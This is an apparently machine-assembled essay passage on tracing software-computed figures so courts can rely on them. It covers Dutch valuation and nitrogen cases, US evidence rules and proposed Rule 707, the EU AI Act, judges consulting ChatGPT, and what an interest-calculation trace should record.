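# Tracing an algorithm's calculations step by step so that courts can rely on them

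## What tracing a calculation means and which computed figures reach a court

Courts often decide cases on figures that software produced, such as the taxable value of a house, the damages owed after a breach of contract, the amount a benefits office wants repaid, or the likelihood ratio that links a DNA sample to a suspect. Tracing such a figure means following the calculation from the input data, through each rule and intermediate value, to the result. People disagree about how much of this a court needs before it may rely on the figure, and they make the dispute harder to resolve by using words like "transparent" and "explainable" for several different checks.

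A Dutch property tax case shows the problem on a small scale. In 2016 the seaside municipality of Castricum valued a resident's home at €320,000. The owner thought this far too high, because he believed an earthquake had damaged the house, and he asked how the municipality had arrived at the sum. It could not answer. The number came out of valuation software, and as Kayser-Bril reported in *Dutch city uses algorithm to assess home value*, the officials were unable rather than unwilling to account for it. The Amsterdam court of appeal still had to rule on the €320,000 and give reasons. It noted that the municipality had breached its legal duty to account for the figure, ordered it to pay the court costs, and then upheld the valuation anyway, because the price per square metre matched what nearby properties had sold for around 2016. (The owner had also turned down nine offers of a visit to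 assess the damage, which cannot have helped him.)

### Five questions about one sum

A simpler example is a worker's claim for unpaid overtime. A payroll program calculates the debt as €1,980, made up of €1,800 for 120 hours at €15 an hour and a 10 percent supplement of €180 for late payment. A court might want to ask at least five questions about this figure.

1. Can someone follow the steps? This takes a trace, a record of the inputs, rules, formulas and intermediate values that lead from the data to the final figure.
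2. Does the same input give the same figure? To find out, someone has to recompute it, which means working it out again from the same inputs and rules, by hand or with other software.
3. How often is the system wrong? Validation answers this: a tester runs the program on cases with known answers and counts the errors.
4. Can an outsider examine it? Auditability is the property of a system that lets an outsider examine its records and test its results after the event.
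5. Why did it give this result? An explanation is an account of why the system gave this result and what would have changed it, in terms a person can use.

A yes to one of these questions tells us very little about the others. Suppose the payroll program prints every line of the overtime sum, and a clerk working by hand also gets €1,980. But the program rounds each shift down to the whole hour before adding, and when a tester runs it on fifty workers whose true hours she already has, it underpays most of them. It therefore fails validation, even though the trace is complete and the recomputation agrees. *StructureClaw* (2026) makes the same distinction in engineering. It describes language-model software that carries out structural calculations and logs each action, and it warns that the log alone does not prove the engineering correct. Its benchmark therefore also compares the results with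 reference models and fixed numerical answers.

Suppose the screen shows only €1,980, without the lines of the calculation. The vendor has tested the program on a thousand payroll files and found three errors. That is respectable validation, but the court cannot tell whether this worker's file is like the three with errors. A clerk who has the timesheets and knows the pay rule could still recompute the sum and catch a wrong total, but she could not say where the program went wrong.

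A program can also print every step of a calculation and still give a different result when it is run again on the same file. If it looks up the late-payment percentage on a website each time, Friday's printout may be complete, but Monday's run may give €2,070 because the percentage has risen to 15.

A calculation can also be explained without being auditable, and vice versa. The employer might write to the worker that the supplement was 10 percent because it paid within thirty days, and would have been 20 percent if it had paid one day later. The worker can use that explanation, but it remains untested if the employer lets nobody see the records or run the program. Conversely, an accountant with full access might trace the supplement to a table entry labelled "B7" and find that no one at the company remembers why its value is ten.

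*Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that people affected by an algorithm need, above all, access to test it, since nobody can cross-examine it. Software can be tested more precisely than a human decision-maker. If a score of 0.73 fell short of a threshold of 0.80, a tester can change one input at a time and see exactly which changes would have raised the score to 0.80, without reading the vendor's code.

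Even establishing whether a trace exists can be difficult. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers that AI research agents wrote, measures traceability claim by claim, separately from accuracy. It recommends asking which run produced a number, not merely whether the number appears somewhere in the records. The figure 1,980, for example, may well appear in the payroll logs because another worker was owed that amount. In the study's held-out sample, a cautious automatic checker could certify 23 percent of claims as traceable, with over 90 percent precision. Most of the claims it could not certify were in fact traceable, so a person should examine a figure that fails the automatic check before anyone rejects it.

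Some of the confusion over terms comes from computer science, where a full log can count as an explanation. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) separates three levels of explanation. A descriptive explanation reconstructs every step from input to output, and mostly only coding specialists can read it. A logical explanation gives the reason for each step, which helps to prove that a program meets its specification. An argumentative explanation gives the ultimate grounds for the output, which are the data and the procedure. An election result, for example, depends on both the ballots and the method of computing the majority. A trace supplies a descriptive explanation, but a litigant who asks "why?" usually wants something closer to an argumentative one.

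### What counts as a step

How much a trace is worth depends on the kind of software, because the word "step" does not mean the same thing in each.

A rule-based program applies rules that people wrote and gives the same output for the same input. The payroll program and most tax and benefit calculators are rule-based. Each step applies one rule to particular values. For example, the payment came 22 days late, which is no more than 30, so the supplement is 10 percent. A lawyer can check each step against the contract or statute.

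A statistical model has weights that a computer fitted to past data, and it outputs a score, a probability or, for houses, an estimated price. The Waarderingskamer, the national regulator, explains in *How is the WOZ value assessed?* that Dutch municipalities build their valuation models from sale prices and property characteristics, and that an appraiser checks the result before the owner learns of it. Roughly, the fitting software penalizes wrong predictions and chooses, from a family of candidate formulas, the formula h with the smallest average penalty l(h(x), y) over the past cases, where x is a property's features and y is the price it sold for.

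Suppose the fitting yields a base of €40,000, plus €2,300 per square metre of floor and €100 per square metre of garden. A house with 100 square metres of floor and 500 of garden then comes to 40,000 + 230,000 + 50,000, or €320,000. Anyone can follow that arithmetic, but an owner who asks why a square metre of floor is worth €2,300 has to check which sales, features and penalty were used in the fitting. A statistical model has two layers of steps, fitting and scoring, and a printout of the scoring covers only the second. The fitting can matter a great deal for risk scores. Kirat and colleagues point out that nobody measures crime itself, so models meant to predict crime learn from arrests, and arrest rates differ sharply by neighbourhood and race. A flawless trace of one defendant's score would not show this.

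A language model, the kind of system that chatbots run on, is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the text. None of these steps is an instruction such as "multiply the hours by the rate". The model often also writes out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before or with its answer, and this may look much more like a trace to the user. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* that a displayed rationale is itself generated text and not necessarily a transcript of the computation. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful when it matches the process that produced the answer, but they cannot assume that it does.

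The arithmetic a chatbot writes out is still worth checking, since anyone can confirm that 120 times 15 is 1,800. The same question can also produce different sums, because many chatbots pick among likely tokens partly at random. The calculation is easier to trace when the chatbot passes it to a spreadsheet or a small program, which can leave an ordinary trace.

### How a figure reaches the judge

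The most familiar way for a computed figure to reach a court is as a party's evidence, such as an employer's payroll total or a bank's balance. *The use of data from information systems in court proceedings* (2026) holds that an automated analysis is a tool for drawing evidence out of data, not evidence itself, and that both sides need equal access to information about how an AI system generated or processed the material. In the overtime case, that would mean giving the worker the timesheets and the pay rule along with the total.

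Other figures reach a court in the opinion of an expert who used software as a tool. DNA likelihood ratios come this way, and so did the estimate in Matter of Weber, a New York case in which a witness had used the chatbot Copilot to check his damages figures. The court can at least question the expert, who may not know what the software did. An opinion of the Parket bij de Hoge Raad (2023), the office of the advocates-general who advise the Dutch Supreme Court, quotes De Groot, the court's president, on an older problem, which she calls the knowledge paradox. A judge appoints an expert because she lacks the expert's knowledge, but she needs that knowledge to weigh the report.

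A third group of figures comes from public authorities whose decisions are under review, as in Castricum. The Parket's opinion concerns another such figure, the value of a school building, which a tax official had put at €10,189,000 and the owner at €7,858,000. They agreed on the method and disagreed only about one variable, the share of the building's value that would remain at the end of its expected life. The official had taken his percentages (25 to 27 percent for the shell, for instance) from a national valuation guide. Advocate-General Koopman searched the guide for the observations behind such percentages and found none, and the lower appeal court had remarked at the hearing that it was a pity nobody could see where they came from. Every multiplication in the calculation was visible, but the €2.3 million gap depended on percentages that nobody could trace further back than the guide.

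French law tries to prevent this. On request, an authority must tell a person what data it processed and where the data came from, what parameters and any weights were applied to their case, what operations were carried out, and what part the algorithm played in the decision, subject to secrets that the law protects. This comes close to a statutory description of a trace.

Finally, the court may do the calculating itself. In June 2024 a judge in Gelderland needed to know how long solar panels last to assess a homeowner's claim that his neighbours' roof extension had made his panels 77 percent less profitable. According to the translation in DutchReview's *A Dutch judge used ChatGPT to help reach a verdict*, he estimated the lifespan "partly based on ChatGPT" at 25 to 30 years and therefore set it at 27.5. *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter op weg naar verantwoord gebruik* reports that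 he also relied partly on ChatGPT for the average electricity price. Anyone can see that 27.5 is the midpoint of the range, but nobody can trace how the range itself was reached. This is also awkward for the parties, who can cross-examine an expert but not the court, and who may first learn of the tool when they read the judgment.

### Reasons, contest and appeal

Rules of evidence differ between countries and between these four routes, but a more basic argument for making traceability a condition of reliance is that a judgment must give reasons. A judge who awards €1,980 has to explain why the amount is not €1,500. Van der Wiel (2018), in *Motivering door de Nederlandse cassatierechter*, quotes the Dutch Supreme Court's standard: the reasons must make the decision checkable and acceptable for the parties and for third parties, including any higher court. A judge who says only that a program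 produced the number has given its origin but no reasoning that anyone can check.

The losing party must know which hours and which rate went into the calculation to be able to contest those reasons. The Dutch Supreme Court made a similar point in its 2018 "black box" ruling, which the Parket's opinion quotes. If a decision comes wholly or partly from an automated process, and the citizen wants to check the choices, data and assumptions in it, the authority must let her inspect them. Otherwise the two sides are not in an equal position. In that case, the official could at first only refer to the computer to explain his prices per square metre. An American federal court took a similar view of a Houston algorithm that ranked teachers. Kirat and colleagues report that the teachers could not exercise their right to due process without the equations, the source code (the program's text as its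 authors wrote it), the decision rules and the assumptions.

An appeal court reviews the reasoning of the court below. If that reasoning includes an unexplained number, the appeal judges can either accept the number on trust or start again.

The argument is strong because it does not depend on the software being wrong. Even if the €1,980 is exactly right, the judge has no reasons to give for it, the worker has nothing to dispute, and the appeal court has nothing to review.

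Courts routinely rely on results that nobody in the room can retrace, such as laboratory reports. In a 2015 dispute about the origin of imported garlic, the Dutch Supreme Court accepted that a party does not always need all the underlying data to comment effectively on an expert report. But it also held that the lower court could not dismiss a challenge to an American laboratory's findings merely by calling the laboratory reliable, when those findings could not be checked. This seems about right. How much of the record a party needs will vary, but a good reputation or validation score does not replace the chance to make a real challenge.

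Castricum is the harder case, because there a court upheld a figure with no trace. It supports the argument in one respect, since the reasons in the judgment, which the owner could dispute, were for a second calculation that the court could follow, the comparison with nearby sales. Marlies van Eck, a legal scholar at Radboud University, was more critical. She thought the Supreme Court's principle called for annulment, and that the lesson of the case was that "if the principle is not met, it has no legal consequences".

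Her worry has some force, because the workaround will not work for many other computed figures. A house's valuation can be compared with sales of nearby houses, but a reoffending score or a one-off damages model has no such benchmark. Even in Castricum the workaround was incomplete. When the owner objected that his house was in much worse shape than the ones nearby, the municipality replied that the computation already took this into account, a claim that only a trace could have confirmed.

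Koopman suggests a remedy short of annulment. He writes that when an authority cannot or will not go beyond "computer says no", the natural course is for the judge to correct the imbalance through the burden of proof or the weighing of the evidence. Castricum would then have kept its figure of €320,000 only by proving it some other way, and sales of other houses would probably not prove much about earthquake damage to this one.

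## What the rules require before a court relies on a computed figure

Koopman's proposed burden-of-proof remedy for Dutch tax cases helps once a computed figure is already before the court. But in American federal courts, the judge must rule a figure admissible before a jury may see it, and the Federal Rules of Evidence set very different tests depending on who presents it. The jury, or the judge in a trial without one, can still give an admitted figure no weight.

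### Authentication and expert testimony

Authentication is the least demanding requirement. Under Rule 901(a), a party must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party claims it is. One way to do this for computer output, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe the process or system and show that it "produces an accurate result".

Suppose the overtime claim came before a federal court, with the same numbers in dollars. A payroll manager testifies that the program takes the hours from the time clocks, multiplies them by the contract rate, and has matched the company's books for six years. That would probably do. She doesn't have to produce the lines of the calculation or an error rate, and she may not even know that the program rounds each shift down. (English courts ask for less still, since they presume that a computer was working properly unless someone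 produces evidence that it wasn't.)

Rule 702 is much more demanding, but it governs only witnesses who testify as experts. The party who calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions:

- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury or judge to understand the evidence or decide a fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
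- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

Suppose an accountant runs the same payroll program and gives $1,980 as her expert opinion. Under (b), the other side can ask whether she had all the timesheets. Under (c), it can attack the rounding, because a method that drops part of every shift counts hours poorly. Under (d), it can ask whether she used this worker's rate and the actual date of payment. A validation study would help her mainly with (c). For (d), she needs something close to a trace, or at least a recomputation, because a program with an excellent record still gives a wrong answer if someone types in the wrong rate.

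The Supreme Court's leading cases on expert evidence allow both kinds of proof. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) lists factors a judge may consider: whether the method has been tested, its error rate, the standards that control its use, peer review, and acceptance in the field. New York, where *Matter of Weber* arose, still uses the older *Frye* test, which requires general acceptance. *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) added that a judge may exclude an opinion when only the expert's word connects it to the data. Even with good software, an accountant who cannot show how she got from the timesheets to the total is open to that objection.

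Lawyers have begun to dispute whether an expert's chatbot prompts are part of the method that the other side may inspect. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a case in Connecticut, the historian Naomi Oreskes and her research assistant used a generative AI tool to pick out potentially relevant papers from the defendants' documents. On 18 May 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the plaintiff to hand over the prompts. According to Mondaq's *Court Orders Disclosure Of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts*, he reasoned that how Oreskes narrowed down the documents was part of her methodology. The plaintiff objects that he applied the general test of relevance instead of the narrower rules on expert disclosure. The order was still on hold in early December 2026, pending the district judge's review.

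That dispute concerns a selection of documents, but if the order survives, the same reasoning would cover the prompts an expert used to have a chatbot calculate damages. Such prompts can be revealing. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a Texas case over a fatal explosion, in which an engineer working for 3M produced some 350 pages of ChatGPT history during his deposition, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury found 3M 30 percent at fault. Ontario may deal with the question by rule. Its Civil Rules Committee has proposed a framework that would require disclosure of AI systems, training methods and prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

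### The figure that arrives without an expert

A party can avoid most of these requirements by not using an expert. It can present the printout through an employee who ran the program, or attach a certificate under Rule 902(13), which allows certain computer output to be authenticated without a live witness.

The federal committee that drafts the evidence rules has worked on this gap for three years. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by its chair, Furman (2026), gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to her testimony, so flaws in the program may go undetected. The hearsay rule is unlikely to help either, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine software. An AI-generated damages projection usually has to satisfy only the rules on relevance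 and authentication, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026). Oddly, the projection therefore faces a stricter test if a qualified person vouches for it than if nobody does.

Lawyers disagree about how often this happens. The Justice Department told the committee in May 2026 that the problem had not yet appeared in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, said that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She said that a plain copy of a phone's contents, made with software such as Cellebrite, may need no expert, but if someone feeds that copy into an AI tool that infers relationships between people, the output is an opinion. The same distinction applies to figures, since a bank balance is closer to a copy and a projection of lost profits is closer to an opinion. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that a judge could currently admit Cellebrite's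 analytical conclusions through a lay witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny.

### Proposed Rule 707

The committee's solution was a new Rule 707, which it voted 8 to 1 to publish for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. Under the text published in August 2025, a court may admit machine-generated evidence offered without an expert only if it meets the conditions of Rule 702(a) to (d). This requirement covers evidence that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it, but not the output of simple scientific instruments.

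The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions, and 27 opposed it.

Many commenters objected that the term "machine-generated" is far too broad. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, an association of trial lawyers, worried that the rule would affect location data and surveillance footage, which courts admit routinely. Roth preferred the term "computer-generated conclusions". Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would probably backfire by encouraging unreliable evidence, and some commenters thought it would let parties introduce AI output without a supporting expert.

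Others objected to borrowing Rule 702. One complaint in the hearing testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected in January was that readers would have to translate terms made for human experts into terms for models and algorithms. The committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, advised against a separate standard because experts often present AI output themselves, and their testimony would then have to pass two different tests. The Justice Department opposed any new rule. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the department's letter, which predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" and argued that existing rules already apply to this evidence.

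Cost seems the most serious objection, at least for small claims, because someone who is owed $1,980 cannot hire a software engineer. But the rule would apply only to output that amounts to expert testimony, and a bookkeeper can multiply hours by a rate without being an expert. The expense would fall mainly on parties who want a court to accept a forecast, a classification or a complicated model, where mistakes are also hardest to see.

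### The redraft of May 2026

At its 7 May 2026 meeting, the committee considered three revised versions. One always required an expert to establish reliability before admission, and another also required an expert at trial. Members preferred the third, a compromise under which the party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence", though the court may rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances. Roth took "provide" to mean that the expert need not always testify in person, since parties can already submit an expert's conclusions by affidavit at admissibility hearings.

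The redraft also writes out the four conditions in full, drops the exemption for instruments, and requires reasonable notice to the other side. It does not cover facts of which a court can take judicial notice, such as a distance on Google Maps. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines, following a 2020 statute, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The new term may not be much narrower in practice, because a benefits calculator that only applies written rules arguably makes a "decision" when it sets a debt at €4,000.

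The draft committee note, which would guide judges in applying the rule, is the part most relevant to traces. A judge would consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. She would also consider whether the inputs were good enough, including whether the training data represent the population in the case, and whether someone has validated the process in similar circumstances. Other considerations are whether outsiders, including the opponent, have had access to the system to evaluate it, and whether the opponent knows as much about how it works as a human expert would have had to disclose. Because these are only considerations in a note, a system that keeps no records would not automatically fail.

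According to the note, if nobody can explain a process, the court should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. The party can avoid this finding by having an expert show how the machine was trained and by establishing, for example through validation studies, that it rarely errs.

This is reasonable for something like voice comparison, where a tester can assemble thousands of recordings from known speakers. It is much less convincing for a one-off damages model, because there are no similar cases with known right answers to test it on. Even a good validation study only partly establishes the fourth condition, reliable application to the facts of the case. Requiring the tests to resemble the case helps, but a judge who wants to know whether the software used the right salary still needs to see the salary it used.

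Under the redraft, a party could establish reliability through an expert before trial and then show the jury the output without a witness for the opponent to question. Furman's committee recognized this problem. The opponent could still present its own data or expert, or show that the system had given inconsistent results before. The note also advises judges to consider telling jurors that output is not reliable merely because a machine produced it.

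Proposed Rule 707 is not law. The Advisory Committee decided to hold the redraft for its autumn meeting rather than publish it again. The Standing Committee, which reviews the Advisory Committee's proposals, met on 3 and 4 June 2026, and the resulting report from U.S. Courts (2026) mentions Rule 707 only as an information item under continued consideration. The Advisory Committee had not asked for approval of anything, although some commentators write that the Standing Committee sent the rule back. Any version would also have to go through the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress, as Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* explains. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date the rule could take effect more than three years away.

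The autumn meeting, held in Boston on 15 October 2026 with panels of outside experts, does not seem to have brought the rule much closer to adoption. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) recounts that panelists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, and it reports no vote. By early November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a federal judge who receives a computed figure without an expert has Rule 901 and her general powers over how parties present evidence. She can use those powers to ask what records the system keeps.

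### The Dutch duty to disclose choices, data and assumptions

Dutch law on government decisions pays little attention to who presents the figure. It requires the authority to open up the calculation.

On 17 May 2017, the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled on permits for farms whose nitrogen emissions affect protected nature areas (ECLI:NL:RVS:2017:1259). The authorities had relied on AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen will settle on each area. The court saw a risk that objectors would be unable to see how the program reached its results and so could not argue on equal terms. It therefore held that the responsible ministers must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculations fully, in good time and on their own initiative. Others could then assess these themselves or through an expert and dispute them with reasons,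 and a court could review the resulting decisions.

The Supreme Court followed this reasoning in its "black box" ruling of 17 August 2018 on property valuation (ECLI:NL:HR:2018:1316). The duty it set out is a little narrower, because it arises when an interested person wants to check the figure, whereas the ministers in the AERIUS case had to publish without waiting for a request. This is probably because any neighbour or environmental group might want to challenge a nitrogen permit, while a house valuation mostly concerns the owner.

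"Choices, data and assumptions" is a good working definition of what a trace should contain. In the previous section's valuation formula, which used €2,300 per square metre of floor, the data are the floor area and the past sales. One choice is which sales to count as comparable. An assumption might be that the house is in average condition, which the owner in Castricum disputed. The definition does not include source code, and an authority could publish all its code without revealing why it left out last year's sales. It does not include error rates either, so a municipality could disclose everything the definition covers and still be wrong about a third of its houses, leaving the owners to find the errors.

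The rulings are less definite about what happens when an authority fails to disclose. Neither sets a fixed penalty, so the court applies the General Administrative Law Act. It can annul a decision that lacks sound reasons, let the authority repair the defect, or overlook the defect if it is plausible that nobody suffered from it. When an authority withholds documents that it had to produce, the court may draw whatever conclusions it thinks fit. This discretion explains how Castricum could breach its duty and keep its valuation. A litigant should therefore say what the missing item would have allowed her to dispute. "I was not given the comparable sales, and I believe they were all renovated houses" is harder to overlook than a general complaint about transparency.

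The duty is also limited to public authorities, so it does not cover an employer or bank that submits its own computed total to a civil court.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates the product. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. A tool that reads a case file and proposes a damages award would probably count as high-risk. Software that removes names from judgments would not, and a system that only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task may not either. The Act's recitals also exclude programs that simply execute rules written by people, so an ordinary interest calculator is not an AI system. The high-risk entry covers only use by or on behalf of a judicial authority, so it does not apply to software that a party's own expert runs.

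For systems that do qualify, three articles matter most.

Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events over its lifetime, to help detect risks and monitor how the system operates. The resulting log may contain far less than a trace. For example, it could show that the system processed a certain file at 14:05 and returned €27,500, but include no intermediate values.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for its user, here the court, to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limitations and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. Article 13 gives this information to the judge but not directly to the parties.

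Article 86 gives people the right to demand an explanation of some decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law, such as the GDPR, does not already provide it. In the terms used here it is a right to an explanation, and a court could perhaps satisfy it without disclosing any arithmetic. For example, it could say that the system proposed €27,500 and that the judge adopted the proposal because it matched two earlier awards. The party would learn why the judge accepted the number but could not recompute it.

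These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on this list. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the technical duties but covers only high-risk systems, so anyone who invokes it before that date can expect an argument about whether it applies yet.

### When the judge does the calculating

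Rule 707 would not have applied to the Gelderland judge who used ChatGPT to help estimate the life of a solar panel at 27.5 years, because no party had offered the figure as evidence. General procedural law restricts this practice more than any rule about AI does. Article 19 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure forbids a judge to decide against a party based on information that the party could not sufficiently comment on. In American federal courts, Rule 201 allows judicial notice of a fact only if it is generally known or comes from a source whose accuracy nobody can reasonably question, a standard that a chatbot's range for the life of solar panels would hardly meet. A party may also ask to be heard about the noticed fact.

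Guidance for judges mostly focuses on verification. The judiciary of England and Wales, which has published guidance on AI since December 2023, makes judges personally responsible for what they issue in their name. It warns them that chatbots are a poor way to find new information they cannot verify independently. In interim guidance adopted in July 2025, the US federal judiciary cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and tells users to review and verify its output.

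For a judge, verifying a figure has to mean recomputing the sum and finding a source other than the chatbot for every input, such as the range of 25 to 30 years in the solar panel case.

Under the English guidance, judges also generally do not have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. That is acceptable when a chatbot has helped to tidy a paragraph, but it is a bad rule for figures. If a figure affects the outcome, the parties need to see it and its source before judgment, while they can still challenge it, for example by pointing out that the panels in their case came with a 20-year warranty.

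### What each regime demands

| Regime | Steps | Testing | Explanation | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 901(b)(9) | A description of the process | Some evidence that the result is accurate | None | None under this rule |
| Rule 702(a)–(d) | Enough to show reliable application to this case | Usually relevant to whether the method is reliable | The expert must connect the data to the opinion | In civil cases, normally an expert report before trial |
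| Rule 707, redraft of May 2026 (not in force) | Records and reproducibility, as considerations in the note | Validation in similar circumstances, which can make up for a process nobody can explain | Ordinarily from an expert | Reasonable notice to the other side |
| Dutch case law on public authorities | Choices, data and assumptions | None specified | The decision must have sound reasons | Publication unprompted (Council of State) or disclosure to a person who wants to check (Supreme Court) |
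| EU AI Act, courts' high-risk systems (duties postponed to December 2027) | Event logs, which may omit intermediate values | Accuracy and limitations stated to the court | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | People must learn that such a system helped to decide about them |
| English guidance on judges' own use | The judge verifies the information herself | None specified | The ordinary duty to give reasons | No general duty to describe preparatory work |

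## Making a calculation that someone else can check

The Dutch duty comes closest of these rules to listing what a party should hand over, but "choices, data and assumptions" is too general to guide someone preparing a calculation. Interest on a debt is a good example for working out the details, because the arithmetic is quick and nearly everything the parties could dispute is a legal choice.

Suppose a buyer should have paid an $80,000 invoice on 1 March 2023, and a court wants to know the interest up to 15 September 2025. The rate is 9 percent a year, simple, so interest does not itself earn interest. A year's interest is $7,200 and the period is 929 days, so the interest is $7,200 × 929 / 365, or $18,325.48.

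People who use other conventions would get different answers. Some lenders divide by a 360-day year, some of those lenders also treat every month as 30 days long, and some contracts add unpaid interest to the debt once a year.

| Method | Calculation | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, actual days, 365-day year | 7,200 × 929 / 365 | $18,325.48 |
| Simple, actual days, 360-day year | 7,200 × 929 / 360 | $18,580.00 |
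| Simple, twelve 30-day months | 7,200 × 914 / 360 | $18,280.00 |
| Compounded annually | 80,000 × (1.09^(929/365) − 1) | about $19,620 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. A judge who sees only "interest: $18,580.00" cannot tell that someone divided by 360 and so added $254.52 to the claim. A clerk who recomputes the figure with the same software will get the same total, which may make everyone too confident in it. Even "compounded annually" is ambiguous. If the creditor compounds on the two anniversaries and charges simple interest for the remaining 198 days, the total is $19,688.43.

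In a trace, the number 360 appears on its own line, next to the rule that is supposed to justify it. The buyer can ask which clause of the contract requires a 360-day year. If the seller cannot name one, the parties have found a $254.52 error without hiring anyone.

### What the trace should contain

The first six items below belong in any trace. The seventh applies only if a language model took part.

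1. Each input, with the document it came from. Here that means $80,000 and the due date (both from the invoice), the end date (from the court's order) and the rate. A checker who opens the invoice can find typing errors and misreadings. If the invoice gives the due date as 3/1/2023 and someone reads that in the European way, as 3 January, the period grows to 986 days and the interest to $19,449.86.
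2. The legal rule behind each step, with the version in force on the relevant date. This lets a checker find a repealed rate, a provision meant for another type of claim, or a step with no legal basis at all.
3. The formula, written out in full. A checker can find a wrong divisor, a missing term, or compounding where the rule allows only simple interest.
4. Every intermediate value, such as the 929 days and the $7,200 a year. These show where a calculation went wrong, and they reveal errors that partly cancel. The method with 30-day months comes within $46 of the 365-day figure only because it undercounts the days and also shortens the year. A line reading "914 days" gives this away.
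5. The rounding, including the point at which it happens. A day's interest is $19.726 and some further decimals. Someone who rounds it to $19.73 before multiplying by 929 gets $18,329.17, which is $3.69 too much. With this item a checker can tell a rounding difference from a real mistake, and can notice a program that always rounds in one party's favour.
6. The name and version of the software, and the date of the run. If the publisher later admits that version 4.1 ignored 29 February, a checker will know whether this figure should have been $18,325.48 or is one of those that came out at $18,305.75.
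7. For a language model, the prompt, the model's name, its settings, the sources it retrieved and its full output.

People most often leave out the second item, since software rarely requires it. Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a court must generally apply the law as it stood when the events happened, and that transitional provisions may bring parts of a new law into force at different times. If the statutory rate had changed in January 2024, the interest calculation would need two lines, each with its own rate, dates and provision.

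The seventh item can help a checker find several kinds of error. The prompt may show that the user left out the due date or asked for the highest defensible figure. With the model's name, a checker can look up how well that model does on similar calculations and whether the vendor has since replaced it. The settings record whether the model could run code or search the web, and how much randomness was allowed in choosing among likely tokens. A list of retrieved sources may reveal that the 9 percent came from a three-year-old web page. The full output may contain a warning or a second possible figure that the party did not pass on to the court.

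Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, give a practical model for such a record, although they study investment orders, not law. For each run they stored the provider, the model label, the prompt, the raw response, the values their software extracted from it, the time, and the reason the model stopped writing. The last field mattered because an early limit of 500 tokens had cut off one model mid-answer, and their software had counted the result as a refusal. They raised the limit and began recording whether each response was complete. An expert who keeps only the final number from a chatbot could make a similar mistake and never find out.

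### A spreadsheet with live formulas

For a sum this short, a spreadsheet is probably the best choice. Each input goes in its own cell, one cell subtracts the dates to get 929 days, and another multiplies and divides. The other side can open the file, change 365 to 360 and see how the total changes. Two more columns, for the source document and the legal rule, cover most of the list above.

Someone else can check a spreadsheet calculation only if the party hands over the original file. A PDF shows the values but not the formulas, so it is little better than the total alone. Even in the original file, someone may have typed a number over a formula, so a checker should click on each result cell to confirm that it contains a formula.

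Some spreadsheet defaults are also legal choices. Excel's YEARFRAC function, which returns the number of years between two dates, assumes twelve 30-day months unless the user specifies another basis. A paralegal who multiplies $7,200 by the default result gets $18,280.00 and may not know that she has chosen a day-count convention. Rounding causes trouble too. A cell can display 19.73 while the program multiplies the unrounded number, so someone checking the sheet with a pocket calculator will get $18,329.17 and think the sheet is wrong.

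### A program written from the statute

A tax or benefit calculation may have hundreds of steps, and a spreadsheet of that size is hard to read, so the usual solution is a rule-based program. This is difficult for courts because a lawyer can read the statute and a programmer can read the code, but often nobody can compare the two.

French researchers designed the programming language Catala for this problem. *Catala* (2021), the paper that introduced it, describes a one-to-one match between each paragraph of law and its translation into code. Catala's *Tutorial* shows the statute and the program in one document, with each piece of code beside the text it implements. When Parliament amends a paragraph, the programmer knows which lines to change.

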